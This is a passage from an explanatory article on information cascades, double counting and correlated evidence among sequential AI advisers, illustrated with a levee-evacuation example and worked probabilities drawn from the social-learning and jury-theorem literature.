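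If bulletins keep coming and are independent of one another, the advisers eventually settle on the right action. In the 1992 paper's calculation for an accuracy of 0.75, the probability that the thousandth individual is in a correct cascade is 0.81 without any releases of public information, 0.86 with an average of one release per 1,000 decisions, and 0.98 with ten. Bulletins at these rates could therefore help in a log that runs through a week of flooding. They would probably not help nine advisers who post once each, because even at ten releases per 1,000 decisions, the chance of any bulletin appearing while they were posting would be less than one in ten.

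### A situation that keeps changing

Cascades also become fragile when advisers merely suspect that the situation has changed. In an example from the 1992 paper, each person's signal is 90% accurate and a hundred people have already chosen. Before the next person chooses, there is a 10% chance that the true state is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it changes. Someone whose own signal contradicts the cascade then puts the probability that the crowd is still right at 0.488, so she follows her signal. If the next person's signal also contradicts the cascade, a cascade in the opposite direction begins. The probability of a reversal is at least 0.0935, nearly twice the probability that the state has changed.

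This result doesn't hold for the levee with the same numbers. At an accuracy of 0.7, a 5% chance of change lowers the public belief from 0.753 to 0.728, which a private signal still can't overturn. The chance of change would have to exceed about 10.5% to break the cascade. In this comparison, better instruments make advisers more sensitive to suspected change, because each adviser's own reading counts for more relative to the log.

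Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let the state change with a fixed probability ε after every decision. During a cascade, the old evidence gradually loses its relevance and nothing replaces it. The public belief q therefore drifts back towards one half:

next q = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

At some point it is weak enough for an adviser to use its own signal, and the cascade ends without any bulletin or dissenter. If the state changes often enough, no cascade on a single action ever starts. The condition for one is ε < p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the levee advisers. The longest possible cascade has a length of about

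log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / log(1 − 2ε)

At p = 0.7, that is about 5 posts if the chance of change is 5% per post, and about 27 posts if it is 1%. With nine advisers, a cascade could therefore last to the end of the log at 1% but not at 5%.

The model depends on the probability that the state changes between one post and the next, which is small when software posts quickly. If the advisers post every ten minutes and the state has a 5% probability of changing in that time, the longest cascade lasts about 50 minutes and contains five posts. If they post every ten seconds and the river changes at the same rate, the longest cascade still lasts about 50 minutes but contains around 310 posts. Faster posting therefore makes the officer's log much longer but doesn't correct the cascade any sooner.

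Temporary cascades don't make the recommendations stable, because a single misleading signal can reverse the recommendation each time a cascade expires. *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) proves that, in the long run, actions switch less often than private signals but more often than the state. With a signal accuracy of 0.8 and a 1% chance that the state changes at each step, the state switches on average once every 100 steps, the signals about once every three, and the actions at least once every 44. At the levee's accuracy of 0.7, the same formula gives an average of at most about 40 steps between action switches. Rational advisers would therefore call off and reinstate an evacuation more often than the danger came and went.

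Letting everyone see all past signals doesn't always reduce switching. In Huang's simulations with an accuracy of 0.6 and a 1% chance of change, people who saw the signals switched about 50% more often than people who saw only actions. Frequent switching is therefore poor evidence of whether a group is in a cascade.

Better signals shorten these periods of copying in the model of Moscarini and colleagues, where everyone sees the full history. But Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) find that when people see only a sample of past actions, more precise signals may lengthen the periods of copying, because the sampled actions become too strongly correlated (*Stationary social learning in a changing environment*). They also conclude that a group can stay responsive only if some members regularly act on fresh information, which limits how much anyone can gain from watching others.

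### Advisers that can wait

So far, each adviser has had to post when its turn came. If advisers can choose when to post, they have a reason to let someone else go first. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies firms that may or may not have an investment opportunity. Having one suggests that conditions are good, but a firm can't see which others have one until they invest. In the levee example, an alarm is the opportunity, "evacuate" is the irreversible investment, and an adviser that hasn't posted is still waiting.

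Suppose every adviser with an alarm posts at once. Any one of them would then do better to wait a moment and count the others. But if they all wait, there is nothing to count. In equilibrium they post with a probability λ that makes both choices equally good:

value of acting now = δ × value of deciding after seeing who else acted

The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, represents the loss from delay, and the value on the right rises with λ. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, conclude from this equation that the losses from waiting cancel everything firms could gain from watching one another, so on average they do no better than if they had seen nothing.

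A large group goes through a period of very little activity, then either a surge or a collapse. If waiting also does little harm, firms hold back until they are nearly certain, so they almost never invest when they shouldn't, but they may all fail to invest when they should. In the levee case, the advisers would be silent at first, then either rush to post "evacuate" or stay silent while the levee fails.

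Rapid decisions make herding worse. In Chamley and Gale's investment model, when the time between decisions is very short, the game ends almost at once and investment can collapse through herding. The possibility of herding disappears as the periods get longer. AI advisers that can respond to a new post within seconds are closer to the harmful short-period case than a committee that meets every hour.

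In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997), the agents differ in how good their information is, and each knows only the quality of its own. *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* (Nica, 2011) explains that the best-informed agent moves first because it has the least to learn from the others. The others infer from its move that it was the best informed, and they copy it. The agents therefore arrive on their own at the fashion-leader order, where the log contains only one signal.

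Zhang's abstract states that a cascade always occurs. Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected this and showed that a cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, though the delay remains in the revised equilibrium. A pause is therefore a safer prediction than a cascade after it. Wagner (2018) adds that the length of the pause is a noisy signal to the others, so an adviser would have to interpret silence as well as posts to read the log correctly.

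These models all assume that each agent weighs its own chance of being right against what it loses by waiting. AI advisers have a reason to do this only if someone scores them individually and lets them choose when to answer. If a controller calls them in a fixed order, they no longer have to decide how long to wait, but the outcome can again depend on which adviser answers first.

### Predictions that a test could refute

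The numbers below apply to advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, conditionally independent signals and correct updating. The first and fifth use the 5% prior and the cost ratio of nine, and the others use even odds and equal costs.

1. Advisers who read the log miss more real emergencies than single advisers (38% against 30%) and raise fewer false alarms (11% against 30%). A test has to record the two error rates separately.
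2. Reordering the same nine signals can reverse the final recommendation. Seven all-clears and two alarms produce nine "evacuate" posts if the alarms come first.
3. Raising the first adviser's known accuracy from 0.69 to 0.71 lowers the accuracy of the last post from about 80% to 71%. A few hundred cases in each arrangement should be enough to detect the difference.
4. A contradicting bulletin with an accuracy of 60% makes the next adviser use its own signal again, and it does so as easily after a hundred matching posts as after two. If longer runs need stronger bulletins, the advisers are double counting.
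5. A contradicting bulletin with an accuracy of 60% breaks an "evacuate" cascade but leaves a "hold" cascade intact.
6. If the state changes with a probability of 5% per post, no cascade lasts much longer than five posts, yet the recommendation still switches more often than the state.
7. Advisers that are scored individually and free to choose their moment pause before anyone posts "evacuate". If they differ in accuracy and know their own, the most accurate one posts first.

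## Does sharing reasons and probabilities prevent cascades?

The cascades described so far depend on each adviser adding only one word to the log. Software can easily post more, such as a probability, a set of sensor readings or a page of reasoning. If every adviser reads such posts correctly, most cascades disappear. But if advisers count the same evidence several times, posting probabilities can make the last recommendation less accurate than one-word posts would. The examples below again use an accuracy of 0.7, even odds and equal costs.

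### Seeing signals instead of choices

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues compared people who see only their predecessors' choices with people who also see their predecessors' signals. The same signals lead to the same choices in both cases until a cascade begins. After that, people who see only choices all make the same choice, whatever their own signals. When signals are visible, later people can still switch, because they see each person's signal even if she acted against it, and enough opposing signals outweigh the early ones.

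In the earlier example with two alarms followed by seven all-clears, one-word posts led all nine advisers to recommend "evacuate". If the advisers could see one another's signals, adviser 3 would still post "evacuate", since it would count two alarms against one all-clear. Adviser 4 would face a tie, and everyone from adviser 5 onwards would post "hold". "Hold" is the right recommendation because the probability of failure given all nine signals is only 1.4%.

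One reason the 1992 paper gave for studying only choices is that "actions speak louder than words". Someone who buys a share or turns down a kidney has something to lose by being wrong. An AI adviser that posts "evacuate" usually has nothing at stake, so its recommendation is no more credible than the probability or sensor readings it reports. This reason is therefore much weaker for software than for people.

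### From one word to a number

Raw signals such as drone footage may be too bulky to share, but a probability can let later advisers infer what a signal indicated. If adviser 1 posts 70% and adviser 2 posts 84%, adviser 3 can work out that adviser 2 had an alarm, because an all-clear would have lowered the probability to 50%.

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. An alarm adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and an all-clear subtracts the same amount:

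adviser's log-odds = log-odds of the latest post + log-odds of its own signal

The latest post already reflects every earlier signal, so a reader who reasons correctly ignores the rest of the log. The ninth post therefore counts each of the nine signals once. It favors the correct answer about 90% of the time, as often as the majority of nine answers given without seeing the others.

In *On the convergence of informational cascades*, Lee (1993) established a necessary and sufficient condition for actions to converge on the best one. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the correct action.

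The scale doesn't have to be very fine. Suppose the advisers round their probabilities to the nearest 10%. A cascade then starts only when one kind of signal leads by five, because only then do the next adviser's two possible estimates both round to the same figure. The probability that a cascade eventually forms on the wrong side is

1 / (1 + (7/3)⁵) ≈ 1.4%

compared with about 25% for one-word posts.

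Advisers must also have a reason to post what they believe. If a developer trains an adviser to minimise the squared difference between its posted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), it does best by posting its true belief. If the developer uses the absolute difference instead, an adviser that believes 70% does best by posting 100%. If it posts a, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a = 0.7 − 0.4a, which is lowest at a = 1. Advisers would then post only 0% or 100% unless they believed exactly 50%, and cascades would return even though advisers could post any probability.

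Probabilities also help when advisers differ in how they weigh a missed flood against a needless evacuation. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, found that differing preferences can lead to "confounded learning", in which people keep making different choices but nobody can learn anything decisive from them. An adviser at the levee might recommend "evacuate" because it has strong evidence or because it gives extra weight to avoiding a missed flood. A probability doesn't include that weighting, so the duty officer can apply her own. It also remains informative when emergencies are so rare that every adviser would recommend "hold" whatever its signal.

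### Evidence without a ceiling

Even one-word posts can lead to the truth if someone occasionally receives a signal strong enough to overturn a wrong herd, like the drone picture of a breach. Whether this can happen depends on the advisers' private beliefs. An adviser's private belief is the probability it would give based on its own signal alone, which on the levee is always 0.3 or 0.7. Private beliefs are bounded if they stay away from 0 and 1, as these do, and unbounded if signals can bring them arbitrarily close to both. Unbounded beliefs don't require any signal to be conclusive, and very strong signals may be extremely rare.

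In an earlier version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals has a limit. But unlimited signal strength would be of little use to nine advisers, because they also found that where a correct herd is inevitable and no signal reveals the truth outright, the average time before the herd starts is infinite. Real instruments probably have bounded signals anyway, since any gauge may jam or lose its calibration, and the chance of such a fault limits how convincing an extreme reading can be.

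Unbounded beliefs are even harder to achieve when there are more than two states. Kartik, Lee and colleagues consider signals with normally distributed errors in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021). Suppose a pressure reading equals 1 for a sound levee, 2 for a leak and 3 for a collapse, plus a random error of this kind. A very high reading makes a collapse almost certain, and a very low one makes it almost certain that the levee is sound, but no single reading can make a leak almost certain.

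Learning is still possible because a signal only needs to be able to rule out a wrong action, not identify the right one. With normally distributed errors, this works if a worse state always strengthens the case for the same action. It can fail in cases like Chen's, where the same action is best in the first and third states.

### When advisers read only some of the posts

In many systems, an adviser reads only some of the other advisers' posts. Acemoglu and colleagues (2011) analysed such systems in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* and introduced a condition called expanding observations. Kartik and colleagues explain that, for every fixed K, the probability that an adviser sees only posts from the first K advisers must fall to zero as the line grows. A log that keeps only its first five posts violates this condition, because the thousandth adviser would have at most six signals to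 use, its own and those of the first five advisers.

With two states and unbounded private beliefs, expanding observations are enough for learning. An adviser can always copy any predecessor it observes and do just as well, and it can sometimes do better when its own signal is strong.

More connections don't necessarily help, however. Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, allowed the sets of predecessors that different people observe to be correlated. They used a weaker standard than full learning, requiring only that people do about as well as someone who always receives the strongest possible signal. People always meet this standard if the sets are independent and the network meets a minimal condition on its connections. If the sets are correlated, people can fall short even in a well-connected network. A message server that drops the same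 posts for several advisers at once would create this kind of correlation, and the advisers might not know whether their predecessors had read widely or had the same gaps.

*Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2018) proves that rational herds meet this weaker standard in many settings, including ones where people act in groups or revise their decisions. But for the levee advisers, whose strongest signal is right 70% of the time, this guarantees only 70% accuracy.

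### How miscounting brings the error back

All these results assume that readers know what earlier posts already contain. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who instead treat each earlier action as if it reflected only the actor's private information. Eyster and Rabin interpret this as inattention, since people may realize that others learn from one another but fail to think through what that implies. In an example from Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), a consumer assumes that every buyer of a popular product had independent evidence that it was good.

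Suppose the levee advisers post probabilities and make this mistake. Each adds up the log-odds of all the earlier posts, then adds its own signal. If s₁ is the log-odds of the first signal, s₂ that of the second, and so on, the totals are:

- Adviser 1: s₁
- Adviser 2: s₁ + s₂
- Adviser 3: s₁ + (s₁ + s₂) + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- Adviser 4: s₁ + (s₁ + s₂) + (2s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + s₄ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄

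Adviser 3 counts the first signal twice because adviser 2's post already contained it. Adviser 4 counts it four times. In general, adviser t gives its own signal a weight of 1 and an earlier signal, number τ, a weight of

2^(t − 1 − τ)

Adviser 9 therefore gives the nine signals weights of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The weights add up to 256, so the first signal gets half the total weight.

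If the river forecast wrongly gives an all-clear and the other eight advisers all have alarms, the evidence on the two sides balances and adviser 9 posts a 50% probability of failure. Counting each signal once would give seven more alarms than all-clears and a 99.7% probability of failure.

| What advisers post and how they read it | Ninth post on the right side | Ninth adviser at least 99% sure of the wrong side |
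|---|---|---|
| One word, read correctly | 75% | 0% |
| One word, each post treated as fresh evidence | 75% | 21% |
| Probability, read correctly | 90% | 0.04% |
| Probability, each post treated as fresh evidence | 71% | 26% |

Sharing probabilities gives the best result when advisers read them correctly and the worst when they don't. In the last row, adviser 9 sides with the first signal unless all eight other signals contradict it, so the log is hardly better than a single adviser. Adding advisers after the third lowers accuracy, from 74% for the third post back towards 70% for later ones.

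One-word posts limit the damage because a reader can mistake each one for at most one signal. Eyster and Rabin point out that in the simple two-choice model, naive people make the same choices as rational people and differ only in how sure they are.

The problem also arises when signals can take more than two values. Eyster and Rabin simulated people whose signals ranged from worthless to almost conclusive and who posted exact probabilities. People who update correctly in this setting are certain to learn the truth in the long run. In the simulation, the ninth naive person gave the true state a probability of 5% or less in about 11% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the ninth rational person. Naive people also became confident faster. By the tenth post, 99.7% of them gave a probability above 95% or below 5%, compared with 93.8% of rational people.

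The paper also contains a proof that naive beliefs always converge to certainty, whether right or wrong. In *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in the proof and fixed it without changing the conclusion.

Being certain and wrong can be worse than having no information. In one of Eyster and Rabin's examples, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the error in the stated probability. In the long run, naive people receive an average penalty of about 1/9, whereas someone who ignored the evidence and always answered 50% would receive only 1/16.

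Correct readers can't be confidently wrong so often. Eyster and Rabin prove a limit that holds for any format of posts and any pattern of who reads whom. If the prior probability of failure is π, and the levee will in fact stand, the chance that a correct reader gives failure a probability of at least q is no more than

π/(1 − π) × (1 − q)/q

With even odds and q = 0.99, that is 1 in 99. A city with enough past cases could therefore check for miscounting without knowing how its advisers reason. If, in far more than 1% of the cases where the levee held, the advisers had been 99% sure it would fail, something would be wrong with their updating, or they might have overrated their own instruments.

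Advisers would not necessarily avoid this by trusting one another less. In 13 sets of experimental data that Eyster and Rabin discuss, people followed their predecessors less than they should have. But the balance among the earlier signals matters more than the balance between one's own signal and everyone else's. If each levee adviser counted earlier posts at only half their log-odds, adviser 2 would give the first signal too little weight, yet adviser 9 would still give it about 8.5 times as much weight as its own signal.

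Advisers that post repeatedly make a milder version of the same mistake. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns posting indefinitely and receive a new signal each time. Each remembers what went into her own earlier posts, so she overcounts less. The weight on a signal still grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each step back in time. The three can become certain of the wrong answer even though each would have learned the truth by ignoring the other two.

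### Reading less of the log

Eyster and Rabin mention that naive people do as well as rational ones if each person sees only the immediate predecessor's probability, because they then have no earlier posts to count again. In the levee example, this restriction raises the accuracy of the ninth post from 71% to 90%. But with one-word posts, it lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%, because the previous word is then no more informative than the adviser's own signal.

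Separate logs also help. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested keeping groups apart and combining them later, so that later people can draw on several cascades. If the nine advisers work in three separate logs of three, and the duty officer follows the majority of the three final recommendations, she is right about 83% of the time. If the advisers post probabilities and treat each post as fresh evidence, and she adds up the three final log-odds, she is right about 88% of the time, so splitting the log undoes most of the harm from miscounting.

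The officer can also double count, even if the advisers update perfectly in a single log. If she adds up the log-odds of all nine posts, she counts the first signal nine times, the second eight times, and the last only once. The first three signals then have a combined weight of 24 and the other six a combined weight of 21, so three early errors outweigh six correct signals. She should use only the log-odds in the last post, which already include all nine signals.

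### Learning with the wrong model

Naive herding is a case of learning with a misspecified model, in which people update consistently but are wrong about how the information reached them. One sign is that their beliefs drift predictably. A correct belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next piece of evidence equals its present value. After one alarm in the levee log, a correct reader's belief is 70%, and on average it is still 70% after the second post. A naive reader, who adds up the first two posts as if they were independent, reaches 83% on average. The naive belief tends to move further in the direction it already leans, by more than the next signal can be expected to justify.

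*Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) models a group in which some people observe earlier choices and others don't, and everyone may be wrong about how many do. If people greatly underestimate the number of observers, they mistake copying for new evidence and may settle permanently on the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss real evidence as copying, and their beliefs keep swinging back and forth. If their estimate is close enough to the truth, they eventually choose correctly. An AI adviser would therefore also be wrong to dismiss all agreement as copying.

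*Learning With Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) generalised this analysis to people with different mistaken models of how others reason. Such people can disagree permanently after seeing the same history. As in the earlier paper, people whose models are nearly correct still learn the truth.

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) model people who observe random samples of others' actions but are slightly wrong about how tastes or attitudes to risk vary in the population. Even an arbitrarily small mistake of this kind can make everyone certain of one particular state of the world, whichever state is true. Learning is less fragile when there are fewer possible states, so asking a yes-or-no question about the levee should be safer than asking for a flood height on a continuous scale.

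A small mistake also matters more as the log gets longer. Suppose the levee advisers correctly count the latest posted log-odds in full but also add 1% of every earlier figure. Adviser 9 gives the first signal a weight of 1.29 instead of 1, which is almost harmless. By the hundredth post, that weight exceeds 6,000. Small errors in Bohren's model don't build up like this because each choice can shift beliefs by only a limited amount, whereas a posted probability can include all the miscounting before it.

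In *Correlation Neglect in Games*, Mudekereza (2025) studies people who treat correlated observations as independent. Each person sees a sample of what others do, in which some people are overrepresented, as popular friends are in social networks. People therefore overestimate how precise their estimates are, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. As the correlation rises, fewer of them choose the objectively better action. How well a choice turns out also depends on how many others make it, so the model applies more directly to advisers choosing evacuation routes that may become congested than to the levee question.

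### Double counting in networks of sensors

Engineers encounter double counting when they combine data from several sensors, and they also have a more vivid name for it, data incest.

Suppose the river forecast sends its estimate to the sensor analysis and the pump analysis, and each adds its own evidence and sends the result to the call triage. If the call triage adds the two results, it counts the river forecast twice, even though the other two advisers did their sums correctly. An alarm from the river forecast would then cancel all-clears from both the sensor and pump analyses, whereas the correct probability of failure would be 30%.

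With continuous measurements, the mistake makes the stated precision too high. If a river gauge has a standard error of 20 centimetres, averaging two independent readings reduces the error to about 14 centimetres. Averaging two copies of one reading leaves it at 20, but a system that treats them as independent still reports 14. With four copies, it reports 10. The system will then give too little weight to the next reading, even if it comes from a better instrument. Rules for combining estimates can prevent this if they track where the data came from or allow for unknown overlap.

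Sensors can also form cascades in the original sense. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2010) models a network in which each sensor makes an observation and broadcasts only its chosen action, such as a low-power or a high-resolution mode. Within a finite time, all the sensors ignore their own observations and choose the same action. A faulty or malicious sensor could therefore push the network towards a wrong decision.

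In a second version of the model, each sensor takes into account how its behaviour helps the others. It can reveal its observation or copy the previous action. If it copies, learning stops and it incurs a penalty for the remaining uncertainty. Krishnamurthy proves that this approach can lower the total cost and that the best time to start copying depends on a threshold in the public belief. One way to address the information externality is therefore to make sharing part of the sensor's objective, so that it stops revealing its observations only when further observations are no longer worth their cost.

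### What a written reason reveals

A written reason could help by passing on details of the evidence that a probability leaves out, and by showing which part of a recommendation is new.

Suppose adviser 3's own evidence is an all-clear, but it reads two earlier "evacuate" posts. It could write, "My calls show no flooding. I recommend evacuation only because of the two earlier posts." The recommendation is still part of a cascade, but the next adviser now learns about the all-clear, so evidence keeps accumulating and later recommendations can change. This matches the case in the 1992 paper where people see one another's signals.

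The adviser could also write, "Several callers are worried, and evacuation is the prudent choice." That justifies the recommendation without revealing that the calls pointed against evacuation. An explanation adds no evidence, however detailed it is, if the adviser would have written much the same thing after a different private signal, in this case an alarm.

A reason can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an adviser has three independent readings, each 70% accurate. Two are alarms and one is an all-clear, so they give a 70% probability of failure. If the adviser mentions only the two that support its recommendation, a trusting reader will calculate 84%. A reader who knows that there were three readings and that the adviser leaves out contrary ones can infer the missing all-clear. If every adviser had to report a fixed list of readings, readers wouldn't need to make that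 inference.

Prose also makes repeated evidence harder to recognise. One emergency call about water on Mill Road could become "residents report flooding" in call triage's post, "road closed because of water" in the traffic adviser's and "growing signs of seepage" in a summary of both. The three statements look like separate evidence because their wording differs. To count the call only once, a reader needs its time and an identifying number, which a prose summary may well leave out.

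## What happens when the advisers' evidence has a common source?

Identifying numbers on emergency calls keep a reader from counting the same call twice. They don't help if several advisers rely on the same gauge or base model, because the advisers' evidence then overlaps before any of them opens the log. This overlap violates the assumption behind all the calculations so far, that the advisers' signals are conditionally independent.

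### Nine copies of one signal

Suppose that all nine advisers hold the same signal with probability c, the common-source probability, and hold independent signals otherwise. Each signal still has an accuracy of 0.7, the odds are even, and the costs are equal. No adviser is told whether the signal is shared.

When the signal is common, nine blind answers are worth one. The majority is right 70% of the time, and so is the last post in a shared log. When the signals are independent, the earlier figures apply:

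accuracy of the blind vote = 0.7c + 0.901(1 − c)

accuracy of the last post = 0.7c + 0.753(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, the vote is right about 80% of the time and the last post about 73%. Subtracting one line from the other gives the advantage of voting:

(1 − c) × 0.148

The advantage is 15 percentage points when the signals are always independent, 7 points when they are shared half the time, and zero when they are always shared.

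The second formula assumes that the advisers post by the same rule as before, which they do even if they know c. An adviser whose signal contradicts the first post can tell that the signals don't have a common source, so it reasons as it would with independent signals. An adviser whose signal agrees with the first post has no reason to depart from that post, unless a later post has contradicted it and so revealed that the signals are independent.

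Stopping the advisers from reading one another's answers therefore removes only the error that reading causes. At c = 0.5, blind answers reduce the duty officer's error by 7 points, and independent evidence would reduce it by another 10. Once c exceeds about 0.42, the common source adds more error than blind answers can remove.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. The economists can still all be wrong for the same reason, such as misleading bank balance sheets they all read, a theory about credit markets they all trust, or even weather that gives them all headaches.

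A common source also changes how the officer should read agreement. If nine blind answers are all "evacuate" and the signals are certainly independent, the levee will fail with probability 99.95%. With c = 0.5 the probability is only 71%, because a common signal is by far the most likely explanation for complete agreement. Eight answers against one would be stronger evidence, at 99.7%, because a single dissent proves that the signals are independent. Even a 6–3 majority, at 93%, is stronger evidence than unanimity. Real sources overlap only in part, so one dissenter would prove much less in practice. But even a small c makes unanimity much weaker evidence. With c = 0.01, nine matching blind answers are right 94% of the time, so the officer is wrong in one case in 17, when she might have expected one in 2,000.

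### How many independent advisers are nine worth?

Statisticians often convert a group of dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the mixture above, r equals c. Nine advisers with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent advisers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, derives this limit and notes that it isn't a general bound when some pairs are more strongly correlated than others.

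The formula comes from averaging n estimates. If each has an error variance of v, their average has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out these limits for sources that estimate a quantity, mainly with normally distributed errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes their method as equating the two error variances and solving for the number of independent experts. This works well for water levels. If nine gauges each have a standard error of 20 centimetres and r = 0.5, their average has a standard error of about 15 centimetres, compared with 7 if they were independent. With a thousand such gauges, it would still be about 14 centimetres.

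The formula describes averages, though, and can mislead when applied to a majority vote. In the mixture, the vote of nine is right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for a vote of three independent advisers, even though by the formula the nine are worth only 1.8 independent advisers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number in a normal approximation for majority votes. The approximation correctly gives 90% when the signals are independent, but it gives 72% for the mixture, eight points too low.

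This is because a correlation describes pairs of advisers, while a majority depends on all nine. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock recommendations by three language models, notes that even with three voters the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right together. Zhang's model assumes that the voters' accuracy varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, and that the voters are independent once the accuracy in a given case is fixed. Under this model, with the same average accuracy and the same r = 0.5, the majority of the nine levee advisers is right only 72% of the time.

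Another arrangement in the table is the "opinion leader" model, which the statisticians Boland, Proschan and Tong studied in 1989. In this model, each of the other eight advisers uses the river forecast's signal half the time and its own independent signal the rest of the time.

| How the signals depend on one another | Average r | Effective number | Majority of nine right | Majority of very many right |
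|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| One common signal in half of all cases | 0.5 | 1.8 | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy varies from case to case | 0.5 | 1.8 | 72% | 73% |
| Others use the first adviser's signal half the time | 0.31 | 2.6 | 73% | 70% |

The last arrangement, with an opinion leader, has a lower average correlation than the mixture, but its majority vote is wrong more often. In the mixture, the correlated errors are concentrated in the 15% of cases where all nine advisers are wrong. Five errors are enough to make the majority wrong, so the other four do no further harm. With an opinion leader, a wrong signal from the river forecast misleads just enough of the other advisers to make the majority wrong in most cases.

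So the effective number is a fair guide to the precision of an average and a useful warning against simply counting advisers. But it isn't enough to calculate the probability that the majority is right, which also depends on how the errors combine. Jacobs (1995) writes in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as a smaller or equal number of independent ones, but that sometimes only bounds on that number are available.

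### Jury theorems without independence

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough majority is almost certainly right. In papers published between 1992 and 1995, Ladha showed that shared information typically makes jurors' votes correlated even if the jurors never influence one another, and he proved jury theorems that need much less independence than Condorcet's. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit this work but object that most theorems of this kind don't specify where the dependence comes from. Many of the theorems also still imply that huge groups are infallible, which Dietrich and Spiekermann find hard to believe.

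Their own approach is to hold the common causes fixed. Given the state of the gauge, the training data and everything else the advisers share, the advisers' errors are independent. But some of those common causes are misleading. If a jammed gauge means each adviser is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right 10% of the time, and adding more advisers would lower that figure.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore require only that circumstances are favourable more often than unfavourable. Precisely, for any amount x, the advisers' accuracy must be 0.5 + x at least as often as it is 0.5 − x. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. This limit is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

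The mixture meets this condition. With c = 0.5, the circumstances favour the truth whenever the signals are independent (50% of cases) or the common signal is right (35%), which gives the 85% in the table. The opinion-leader arrangement doesn't meet the condition, because the others are right 35% of the time when the river forecast is wrong, and no equally likely case with 65% accuracy offsets this. As a result, larger groups do slightly worse than a group of nine.

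Changing the number of votes needed for a decision can't remove the remaining error either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that raising or lowering this threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses, and that no other way of combining the votes gets the error to zero. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar minimum error from a model where one normally distributed factor affects every adviser. With a very large number of advisers, the majority is wrong whenever that factor alone is bad enough to make a typical adviser wrong. If each adviser is right 70% of the time and r = 0.5, the majority is right about 73% of the time.

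### When only neighbours share a source

Awaya and Krishna (2026) add correlated signals to the sequential model in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*. The signals form a Markov process, meaning that each depends on the past only through the one just before it. In their interpretation, an adviser has some probability, here called s, of having the same source as its immediate predecessor and so receiving the same signal. Otherwise it has a new, independent source. Three advisers in a row share a source with probability s². Each individual signal is as accurate as it would be without the correlation, so any change in the outcome comes from the correlation.

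In this process, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose s = 0.5 and p = 0.7. If the levee will fail, an alarm follows an alarm with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If it will stand, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The repeated alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 17:13 in favour of failure. But an all-clear after an alarm can come only from a new source, so it has the full likelihood ratio of 7:3 in favour of the levee standing.

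Awaya and Krishna assume that one state is somewhat more likely from the start. In their main example, its prior probability is 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.7. Here, that state is "the levee will stand". If the first adviser posts "hold", everyone copies it, as in the example with rare emergencies.

If the first two advisers post "evacuate" and the third has an all-clear, the result depends on s. With independent signals, the odds that the levee will stand are

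3/2 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 7/3 = 9/14, a probability of about 39%

and the third adviser posts "evacuate" against its own evidence. With s = 0.5, the second alarm counts for less:

3/2 × 3/7 × 13/17 × 7/3 = 39/34, a probability of about 53%

The third adviser now posts "hold", which puts its all-clear in the log. The cascade starts only after three "evacuate" posts in a row, or six if s = 0.8.

This delay doesn't occur in the mixture, where an adviser that disagrees with the log learns that all the signals are independent, so the earlier posts regain their full weight. In the Markov process, the adviser learns only that its own source is new, and the first two advisers may still have shared a source.

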